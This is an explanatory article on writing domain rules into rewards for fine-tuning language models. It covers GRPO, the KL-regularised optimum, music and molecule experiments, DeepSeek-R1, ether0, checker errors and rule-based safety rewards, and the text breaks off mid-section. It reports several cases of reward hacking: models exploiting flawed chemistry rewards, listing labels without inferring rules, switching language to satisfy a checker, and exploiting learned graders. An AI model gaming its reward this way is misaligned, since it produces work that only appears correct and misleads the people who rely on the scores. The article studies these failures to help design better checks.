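# Writing domain rules into the reward when fine-tuning language models: methods, failures and when it works

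## What is being trained and what a rule does to it

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model, which has already learned to continue text from a very large corpus, to a particular use through further training. Many uses come with rules. Hospital software accepts only certain file formats, most drugs have a maximum dose, and a satellite image shows the same harbour however it is rotated. Developers can write such rules into the prompt, show the model labelled examples that follow them, or block forbidden text while the model generates. They can also put the rules into the reward, the number that training aims to increase. To do this, they score each of the model's own outputs against the rules and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

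Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In that branch of machine learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the scores those actions receive. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of a whole output, written π(y|x) for output y and prompt x. Training on a rule can change only these probabilities. Outputs are sampled, or drawn at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a correct answer on one draw and a wrong one on the next.

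Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of outputs supplied as examples. Reinforcement fine-tuning samples outputs from the model being trained and raises or lowers their probability according to their scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, writes both methods as one update. For each token, the update multiplies a coefficient by the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more likely. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in reinforcement fine-tuning it depends on the score and can be negative. For example, a set of correct medication orders contains no overdoses, so SFT lowers the probability of an overdose only indirectly, by raising the probability of other orders. Reinforcement fine-tuning can lower it directly by giving a sampled overdose a negative coefficient. In experiments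 on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat a method that reinforced all correct answers equally and ignored wrong ones. GRPO also used a learned scoring model in those experiments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of negative updates.

Scoring is most attractive where knowledge is easier to test than to demonstrate. One table of maximum doses covers every patient, while labelled examples would have to cover each combination of drug, weight and kidney function. *Learning Domain Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for scoring in image models because domain knowledge is often abstract and specialist labels are expensive. For example, no single labelled photograph expresses the rule that rotating an aerial image leaves its content unchanged, but a program can rotate the image and compare the model's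 answers. In the paper's tests on six aerial-image datasets, stating such properties in the prompt changed the accuracy of a small Qwen2.5-VL model by at most 0.2 percentage points. A result from one small model is weak evidence against prompting in general. Much knowledge is also easier to demonstrate than to test. A physician can write a sensible order for an unusual patient far more easily than a programmer can write a test for that order.

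### A running example

Consider a model that writes medication orders. The prompt contains a patient's chart: age, weight, kidney function, allergies and diagnosis. The output is a JSON object, a piece of text with named fields that software can read, giving the drug, the dose, the frequency, a supporting guideline and a short note. The hospital has four rules:

- The object matches the schema, the list of required fields and their types.
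- The daily dose stays under the maximum for that drug and patient.
- The order cites a guideline that supports it.
- The note is brief.

Suppose for now that only the dose rule counts. An order scores 1 if its dose is at or below the maximum and 0 otherwise.

### One GRPO update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) evaluates each output relative to other outputs for the same prompt. The following example shows a single update on one patient's chart.

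1. The current policy samples a group of orders. Four will do here; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. The checker, a program that tests outputs against the rule, scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1.
3. The training program computes the group's mean, 0.5, and its standard deviation, also 0.5 because every score lies exactly 0.5 from the mean.
4. It subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The results, +1, −1, −1 and +1, are the advantages: how much better or worse each order did than expected.
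5. Every token in an order receives that order's advantage. The program changes the parameters so that tokens in the two good orders become more probable and tokens in the two bad orders less so.
6. Two brakes limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to move an output's probability further once its ratio to the old probability has gone beyond a set margin in the rewarded direction. The KL penalty charges for distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

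Step 5 penalizes the correct tokens in a bad sample along with the wrong ones. If an order names the right drug but the wrong dose, the update also lowers the probability of the tokens that name the drug. Other samples with the same drug and a permitted dose raise it again, so over many groups the difference accumulates in the dose tokens.

An order's advantage depends on the other scores in its group. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. When all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the chart affects training only through the KL penalty. A rule that the model always follows or never follows therefore gives no signal. If 1% of sampled orders follow a rule, a group of four contains at least one success about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time.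 *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a GRPO variant called DAPO that trains only on groups containing both correct and incorrect answers.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that multiplying every score by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation also grows tenfold. This complicates the simple account of how strongly a reward constrains the model.

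### The KL penalty and the policy it leads to

The simple account starts from the objective that most reinforcement fine-tuning methods approximate, the expected reward minus a charge for leaving the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ the reference model and r the reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours outputs the reference model rarely produces. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: it preserves useful features of the reference distribution and limits over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the results have stopped improving.

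This objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Treat the probability of each output as a free variable, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative to zero:

r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

The constant λ enforces the sum. Solving for π(y) gives the best policy π′:

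π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β). *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reads this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

Dividing one output's probability by another's cancels Z(x), so a reward gap between two outputs multiplies their odds by exp(gap/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula throughout their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A bonus of 1 for respecting the dose limit multiplies the odds of a compliant order by 2.7 at β = 1, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. How much this raises the share of compliant orders depends on their share under the reference model.

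| Compliant share in the reference model | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.9995% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.7 in 100,000 | 18% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the ratio of the bonus to β determines how binding a rule is. The formula can also be used to find the bonus needed for a given violation rate. If 30% of the reference model's orders exceed the dose limit and the hospital will tolerate 1%, the bonus must be about 3.75 times β. If it will tolerate only one in 10,000, the bonus must be about 8.4 times β. Each further tenfold reduction requires adding about 2.3 β, and no finite bonus brings the rate to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability, the optimal model does too.

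An output to which the reference model gives probability zero stays at zero, since any number times zero is zero. In practice, very rare outputs are almost as hard to reinforce. At β = 0.1 the table gives 18% compliance from a starting rate of 1 in 100,000, but training has to sample a compliant order before it can reinforce one, and at that rate only about 1 in 1,600 groups of 64 samples contains any. The results in *DeepSeekMath* are consistent with this. After reinforcement learning, the model's most common answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of several samples was right did not improve. Training had moved probability towards answers the model could already produce.

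Training preserves the reference model's preferences among outputs with the same score. If the model writes one permitted drug fifteen times as often as another, a reward that only tests the dose leaves the ratio at fifteen to one for every value of β. When scores differ, β determines how much extra reward an output needs to outweigh a lower probability under the reference model. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good output had reward 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and a better one had reward 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of just 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring output by more than 10⁴³, so any small unevenness in how a rule awards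 points becomes an overwhelming preference.

Some developers drop the KL penalty, as *Reasoning Curriculum* does to encourage exploration. With β at zero, any policy that puts all its probability on top-scoring outputs is optimal, however odd those outputs are. Only the starting point and the number of updates then keep the trained model near the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to maximising expected reward. If that is right, the KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove its cause.

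GRPO converges to a slightly different policy from the one the exponential formula gives when β is small, and the difference can be large when β is higher. Vojnovic and Yun, in an analysis that leaves out clipping, found two reasons. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, and GRPO's penalty has the gradient of the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. Suppose a model chooses between one compliant and one non-compliant order, and the reference model gives the compliant one a probability of 1%. With β = 1 and a bonus of 1, the exponential formula raises that to 2.7%, while their large-group solution for GRPO gives 51%, whatever the bonus. With β = 0.1, both give more than 99%. Correcting the penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation restores the exponential form. In ordinary GRPO with a single pass-or-fail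 rule, therefore, changing β affects the result but changing the size of the bonus does not. Bonus size starts to matter when several rules share a reward.

### Early uses in music and chemistry

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, through control theory in the 2000s, to language-model research, which largely rediscovered it. Two early projects used this form to impose domain rules on small pretrained networks, and both reported enough detail to show how the formula works in practice.

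In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a recurrent network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered, and 63.3% of its notes were excessively repeated. They turned rules from a textbook on melodic composition into a reward: stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolve large leaps, repeat short motifs, give the melody a single highest and a single lowest note, and do not repeat one note too often. Their objective was the reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the network, so c had the same role as β. They tried three training algorithms, two of them derived from this objective. With the better of those two, excessively repeated notes fell to 0.02%, the share of notes in a motif rose from 5.9% to 73.8%, and the share of melodies starting on the tonic rose from 0.9% to 28.7%. In 192 listener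 ratings, melodies from all three tuned models scored significantly higher than those from the original network.

The network did not learn every rule. Melodies with a single highest note became rarer, falling from 64.7% to 59.4%. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the reward weights, because each excessive repetition lost 100 points while unique extremes earned 3 points at the end of the melody. Timing probably contributed too, since training halved the value of a reward for every step of delay, so 3 points ten notes ahead counted for about 0.003. Without the reference copy, a network trained on the music rules alone drifted until its notes were about as likely, under the original network's probabilities, as random choices among the 38 options.

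Their second experiment, on molecules, showed that the reference copy cannot prevent a model from exploiting flaws in the reward. The network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the reward favoured validity, ease of synthesis, drug-likeness and logP, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat compared with water. The model scored well by writing the single atom N over and over, or an endless chain of carbon, so Jaques and colleagues added penalties for both. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417 even though the reward included it. Simple carbon-rich strings were easy to get right, scored well on the other measures, and were already probable under the original network, so the KL penalty for them was small.

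Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017) presented the method later known as REINVENT in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They pretrained a network on 1.5 million known molecules, then fine-tuned the policy to minimise the squared difference between its log-probability for a molecule and a target. The target was the molecule's log-probability under the pretrained network plus σ times a score between −1 and 1. This is the exponential formula with σ in place of 1/β.

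The first test was to avoid sulphur. A valid molecule without sulphur scored 1, an invalid string 0 and a molecule with sulphur −1. With σ = 2, the gap of 2 between molecules with and without sulphur should multiply the odds of a sulphur-free molecule by e⁴, about 55, and raise the sulphur-free share from 66% to 99%. The trained network reached 98%, while the average molecular weight fell only from 371 to 367. Validity rose only from 94% to 95%, where the same arithmetic gives nearly 99%, so the policy had not fully reached its target after 1,000 training steps. Plain reinforcement learning on the score alone also reached 98% sulphur-free, but it did so by writing long carbon chains with an average molecular weight of 585.

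A second task rewarded similarity to the arthritis drug celecoxib, after the team had removed celecoxib and its close relatives from the pretraining data. The tuned network wrote celecoxib about a third of the time and a variant lacking one methyl group another third. The variant scored lower on similarity, 0.87 against 1, but the pretrained network gave it a higher log-probability, −15.2 against −19.2. With σ = 15, the difference in score favoured celecoxib by 3.9 and the difference in log-probability favoured the variant by 4.0, so the two nearly cancelled out.

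The last task rewarded molecules that a separate statistical model predicted to be active against a dopamine receptor. The share of predicted actives rose from 3% to 97%. With known actives removed from the pretraining data, the share still reached 96%, but both the pretrained and the tuned network became about three times less likely to produce actives from a held-out test set. Tuning raised the probability of producing these test-set actives about 250-fold with one pretraining set and 300-fold with the other, so it left the disadvantage from removing known actives almost unchanged.

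### How rules differ

Musical rules such as staying in key tolerate exceptions, unlike the rules of a file format. The rules for medication orders also differ in whether they tolerate exceptions, and they differ in three other ways. The table adds a fifth rule, that listing the same facts in a different order should not change the prescription.

| Rule | Tested by | Strictness | Applies to | Exceptions |
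|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid schema | Program | Absolute | One order | None |
| Maximum dose | Program with a dose table | Absolute, or a tolerated rate | One order, or a rate across orders | Some patients |
| Supporting guideline | Program for existence, reader for support | Usually a tolerated rate | One order | Cases no guideline covers |
| Brevity | Program for length, reader for omissions | Average or typical length | One order, or an average | Complicated cases |
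| Same chart, different order of facts | Program comparing many samples | Small permitted difference | The distribution of orders | Rare |

Where errors enter depends on whether a program can check the rule. A parser returns the same result every time it checks a given order. Judging whether a guideline supports a prescription requires a clinician or a grader, which is a second language model that checks the order against a written criterion. The policy then trains on their mistakes as well as their good judgements.

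A reward bonus alone cannot enforce a rule that must never be broken, because the optimal policy still gives every violation some probability. Such a rule needs an additional safeguard, such as a filter that rejects any order over the dose limit. Training is better suited to a statistical rule, such as one requiring at least 99% of orders to stay within the limit. Belomestny and colleagues give the standard form for statistical rules, in which the policy maximises one expected value while keeping others above fixed thresholds.

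The rule about reordered charts applies to pairs of outputs, so an order for 500 mg can be checked only against what the model writes for the rearranged chart. Because sampling is random, a fair check compares the two output distributions. Cao and colleagues do this for rotated aerial images by penalising the divergence between the model's output distributions for the original and the rotated image. They also measure that divergence on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply each sampled answer's advantage by one minus the result, so the update gives more weight to samples for which the two distributions agree.

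Rules that usually hold but have exceptions are the easiest to get wrong, because a strong bonus applies just as strongly in the exceptional cases. Suppose the reward gives 1 for a short note and nothing for a necessary warning. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy divides the odds of a long note by 22,000 for every patient, including one whose kidney function calls for three more sentences of warning.

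## Rules that a program can check

A program can fully or partly test each of the hospital's four rules. Researchers call training on such tests reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the training recipe for the language model Tülu 3. Their survey, *Checking the Checkers*, covers 58 studies of errors in such rewards. Of the 46 that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical, so the evidence on how checker errors affect training comes from a narrow range of models and tasks.

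### From a rule to a number

A checker extracts the answer from the output, parses it into a form that software can handle, tests it and returns a number. Because the output usually contains reasoning as well as an answer, developers ask the model to put the answer in a fixed place, such as a box or between two markers. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

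The test itself can take several forms:

- A schema or format check needs only the output.
- A comparison with a reference answer needs an answer key and a way to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal.
- Unit tests run generated code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.
- A solver tests whether a proposed solution, such as a staff timetable, satisfies a set of constraints.
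- A simulator or predictive model estimates a physical consequence, such as how well a molecule dissolves.

For the medication orders, a checker could look like this:

```
score(output, chart):
    answer = text between the answer markers in output
    order = parse_json(answer)
    if parsing failed or order does not fit the schema: return 0
    daily_dose = order.dose_mg × order.times_per_day
    if daily_dose > maximum(order.drug, chart): return 0
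    if order.guideline is not in the guideline index: return 0
    if word_count(order.note) > 60: return 0
    return 1
```

Suppose a patient has pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, and the model orders 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day, cites a real pneumonia guideline and adds a one-line note. Amoxicillin is a penicillin and could kill this patient, but the order scores 1 because the program doesn't check the allergy listed in the chart. An order for 0 mg would also score 1, because the program has an upper limit on the dose but no lower one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls such outputs accepted errors and gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit.

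### Choices in scoring

The program above gives an order with one mistake the same 0 as gibberish. A graded score could give 0.5 to an order that has a valid schema but too high a dose. This helps early in training, when no sampled order passes every test and GRPO has no differences to learn from. However, GRPO's normalisation makes the size of the partial credit hard to control. If four orders score 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect order would get in its place. The partly correct order gets a smaller advantage than a perfect one only when both are in the same group. With scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the advantages are about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90.

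The designer also has to decide what reward to give an output that can't be parsed. Here it gets 0, the same as a well-formed overdose, so the reward doesn't favour either. A designer can easily rank the two the wrong way round, as in the sulphur task of Olivecrona and colleagues, where gibberish scored higher than a well-formed violation. Some designers subtract points for invalid output, for example when training models to write process diagrams. Some outputs can't be parsed only because they reached the length limit before the answer. Penalising these adds noise to the reward, since the reasoning up to that point may have been sound. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving them out of the update helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

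Most checkers test only the result, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning earns full reward even if the designer wanted valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a case from inductive logic, where models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but the checker tested only whether the labels came out right. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels without inferring a rule.

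A program can check a model's reasoning steps if the model writes them in a formal language. Lean, a proof checker, verifies every step of a mathematical proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. When the reasoning is in ordinary prose, simple programs can mostly check only surface features, such as its length or language.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of reward popular in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a pretrained base model using GRPO without SFT, sampling 16 outputs per question. The reward was the sum of an accuracy part and a format part, weighted equally. For mathematics problems, the accuracy part compared the model's final answer with the reference answer. For programming problems, it compiled the model's program and ran it on test cases.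 The format part rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single answer per problem.

If the scores for format and correctness are each 0 or 1, adding them gives a wrong answer in the right format half the maximum reward. This suits a base model that has not been trained on the format, because it can start learning the format before it solves any problems. But part of the reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

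For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict a quality score. They had observed that policies exploit these models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have required a lot of computation and complicated the training process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, the researchers added a language-consistency reward. It equals the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, so a passage with 180 such words out of 200 earns 0.9. In their comparisons this reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. R1 also used learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety. The researchers limited the preference-based rewards to the last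 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### ether0, a chemistry model

Chemistry has a wider range of checkers. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that the research organisation FutureHouse built from Mistral-Small. The training set has 640,730 problems of 18 types. Every answer is a molecule or a reaction written in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters.

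| Task | What the checker tests |
|---|---|
| Convert a chemical name or a description to a structure; predict a reaction's product | Match with the known molecule |
| Complete a fragment of a molecule | Validity and plausibility |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula, with or without specified functional groups | Atom counts, groups and plausibility |
| Work out the structure of a natural compound | Similarity of at least 0.7 to the known structure |
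| Make a molecule more or less soluble | Solubility from a predictive model, required similarities to the original, plausibility |
| Propose a one-step synthesis | Ingredients on sale, and a predictive model that gives the target as the product |
| Nine types of multiple-choice question, such as toxicity and smell | Match with the option that experiments support |

The multiple-choice questions cover properties that no program can predict accurately. The team used molecules whose properties chemists have already measured as the answer options, so a program can grade each answer by comparing strings.

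The team first used SFT to teach the model to reason before answering, on 14,021 examples derived from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They kept examples with wrong answers, since R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. They then trained separate specialists with GRPO and gathered 186,010 of their outputs. They used these outputs to teach a single model all the tasks, then ran GRPO again on that model. The reward was the format score times the accuracy score, each 0 or 1, so a correct answer in the wrong format earned nothing. The exception was the specialist for molecular formulas, functional groups and natural compounds, which earned 0.5 for a molecule with the right formula that failed another requirement.

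Up to 90% of the groups in a batch had identical scores and so gave no useful signal. The team kept a list of problems that had recently produced mixed scores and drew part of each batch from it. For reaction prediction, this kept the share of useful groups above 40%, compared with nearly 20% without the list. *ether0*, the project's announcement (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), reports that accuracy on one task with no SFT examples stayed at 0% for 100 training steps, then began to improve after the model happened to get some answers right.

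The paper's main comparison with supervised training is on reaction prediction. After 46,000 training examples, ether0 reached 70% accuracy on the test set. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised network trained on nearly 480,000 labelled reactions, reached 64.1%, and versions retrained on ether0's smaller dataset stayed below 30%. This is good evidence that a pretrained language model needs fewer examples than a network trained from scratch. It is weaker evidence about whether rewards work better than labels, because the two systems also differ in size and pretraining. A cleaner test would use supervised fine-tuning to train the same language model on the same reactions.

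The Molecular Transformer also served as the checker for the synthesis task, where it predicted the product of each proposed reaction. If its error rate there was similar to its rate on the test set, many of the synthesis rewards were wrong. Its actual error rate there could be much lower, because the team generated the synthesis targets from well-established reaction types.

The plausibility test exists because the model found loopholes. The team tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard drug-likeness score, and the model got around them. To reach a required number of oxygen atoms it inserted peroxides, which contain two linked oxygens and are often unstable. To raise solubility it added hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogens and are often toxic. The team replaced these tests with a comparison against known chemistry:

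1. They collected molecules that chemists had actually made, and cut out every ring and every atom together with its neighbours up to two bonds away.
2. They stored these pieces in Bloom filters, compact data structures for testing whether an item belongs to a set.
3. They cut each proposed molecule up in the same way and rejected it if any piece was missing from the filters.

This test is deliberately strict and rejects even sound molecules if they contain a new kind of ring. It still allowed nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but unwelcome in drugs, and the model began to overuse them. The team therefore listed undesirable features, including nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and saturated chains of seven or more carbons. For several tasks, they removed answers with these features from the specialists' outputs before training the single model on them. In the last 50 of 434 steps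 of the final GRPO run, they also gave correct answers in the open-ended design tasks a bonus of 1 if the answers had none of these features. Models in the molecule experiments of 2016 and 2017 had already exploited the reward by producing long carbon chains.

ether0's rewards did not cover the content of its reasoning, which deteriorated during training. The model began to invent chemicals and switch into other languages. When the team filtered out passages with Arabic characters between two training stages, the model started using Cyrillic characters in the next stage.

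### When the checker is wrong

A checker can accept an incorrect output or reject a correct one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect outputs accepted, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct outputs rejected. Many rewarded outputs can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a weak policy writes 1,000 orders, of which 100 are correct, and the checker accepts 86% of the correct ones and 2% of the rest. It rewards 86 correct orders and 18 incorrect ones, so about one rewarded order in six is wrong.

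Checkers that compare a model's answer with a reference answer err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, sampled answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and labelled them with GPT-4o, whose labels agreed closely with human ones. They then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. Typically, they failed to match equivalent expressions, such as 0.5π and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. The checkers rejected more correct answers when a stronger model wrote them. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the answer or the reference as the main cause of these wrong rejections.

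What a checker accepts also depends heavily on its configuration. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would allow.

Unit tests tend to err the other way, accepting wrong programs, because no test suite covers every input. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned reward from a deployed test suite but failed a more extensive one. Only 47.6% were definitely wrong, with a confidence interval from 36% to 61%. The rest included correct programs that failed because an added test was defective, used an input the task did not allow or ran out of time. Counting every disagreement with a stricter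 suite as a false acceptance would therefore roughly double the estimated error rate. Language models can also write defective tests. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair weak suites wrongly rejected the reference solution.

For errors that strike at random, a short formula gives the effect on training. Let a be the false-acceptance rate, b the false-rejection rate, and c equal 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected score is

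a + (1 − a − b) · c

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant term a. This leaves the gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect outputs, which the errors have shrunk from 1 to J = 1 − a − b. If J is positive, training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to produce incorrect outputs. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update again but not its direction.

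Some experiments fit this account well. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, giving J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4. The kind of error also matters. In code generation with J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

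In practice, a checker's false rejections moderately reduce the gains from training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. When they had a small language model re-examine every answer that the checker rejected, the average reached 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer. The rules alone therefore produced most of the gain, even though they rejected many correct answers. On general science questions, where the checker recognised only 47% of correct answers, the re-examination added 3.6 points. When they fine-tuned the small model to judge answers more accurately, the mathematics average fell to 55.6, because the policy found patterns that the tuned model wrongly accepted.

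Benchmark gains alone are weak evidence that a checker is accurate. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's benchmark score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining.

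False acceptances do not always teach the model errors either. In the studies Gupta and Joshi review, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2. The danger is greater when accepted errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with a checker that accepted numerical answers within some distance of the true one. Keeping only the half of that range above or below the true answer lowered the initial false-acceptance rate but made the trained models worse, probably because errors on one side push the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. The medication checker has the same defect because it accepts every dose below the maximum, including doses too small to work. A minimum dose for each drug would correct this.

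Policies also adapt to false rejections. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English answers.

Before training, developers can look for both kinds of error by fuzzing the checker, which means running it on many generated outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* compares each decision with that of a stricter checker and treats any output that only the looser one accepts as a possible exploit. To test a checker for medication orders, a developer could take correct orders and rewrite 500 mg as 0.5 g, which the checker should still accept, or substitute a drug to which the patient is allergic, which it should reject. Passing these tests shows only that the checker handles the cases tried. Almost all published error rates also come from fixed sets of outputs, while a policy's outputs change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend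 measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

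## Rules that another model must judge

Some rules need a model as the grader, because no program can reliably tell whether a guideline supports a prescription, whether a refusal is judgmental or whether an explanation is clear. Training uses the model's verdict in the same way as a program's score.

The simplest way to use a grader is to ask it for an overall mark out of ten, which leaves the choice of criteria and their weights to the grader. In most of the methods below, the grader answers narrower questions and a formula combines the answers.

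### Turning safety guidelines into questions

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an early and well-documented example, OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that politely refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The usual method trains a reward model to predict how people rank responses, but any gap in the raters' instructions then carries over into the reward. For example, some raters preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. The first model trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in the test set, because the raters' comparisons contained too few examples of such refusals rated badly.

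The rule-based method works as follows:

1. The researchers split the safety guidelines into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".
2. They write rules that rank combinations of propositions. If a request calls for refusal, a short apology with a clear refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is flawed, and a response with the harmful content is unacceptable.
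3. A grader answers yes or no to each proposition, and its probability of answering yes becomes a numerical feature of the response. Multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions gives further features, such as the probability that the response is ideal. The grader had no safety training, because such a model labelled forbidden content more precisely.
4. A language model writes four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for refusal, these could be one ideal response, two flawed ones and one unacceptable one. The researchers know the correct ranking because they asked for each type.
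5. A fitting program chooses a weight for each feature so that the total reward reproduces the ranking.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot on the total reward.

The total reward adds the weighted features to the score of an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI had trained on rankings of helpfulness alone:

R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(p, c)

Here p is the prompt, c the response, R_rm the reward model's score, φᵢ a feature and wᵢ its weight. The weights minimise a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which response a should rank above response b:

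L(w) = average of max(0, 1 + R_total(p, c_b) − R_total(p, c_a))

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response's total reward is at least 1 higher than the other's. Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 to a polite refusal and 2.0 to instructions for a burglary. With all the rule weights at zero, the loss for this pair is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the rules have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points to bring the loss to zero. Because the loss uses the total reward, the fitted weights compensate for the errors of the particular reward model used in the fitting.

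Each type of response has only about 20 features, so fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand. The share of refusals with the ideal style was 2.9% with small hand-set weights, 67.5% with hand-set weights ten times larger, and 76.7% with fitted weights.

People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The smallest grader's mean accuracy on these responses was 44%, no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The next two sizes reached 68% and 75%, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, reached 94%. That last figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the instructions against the same labels. Training with a larger grader also produced a chatbot that refused fewer harmless requests.

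In the human evaluation, members of the research team judged responses without knowing which model had written them. Of the 353 prompts, 283 called for a normal answer and 70 for a refusal.

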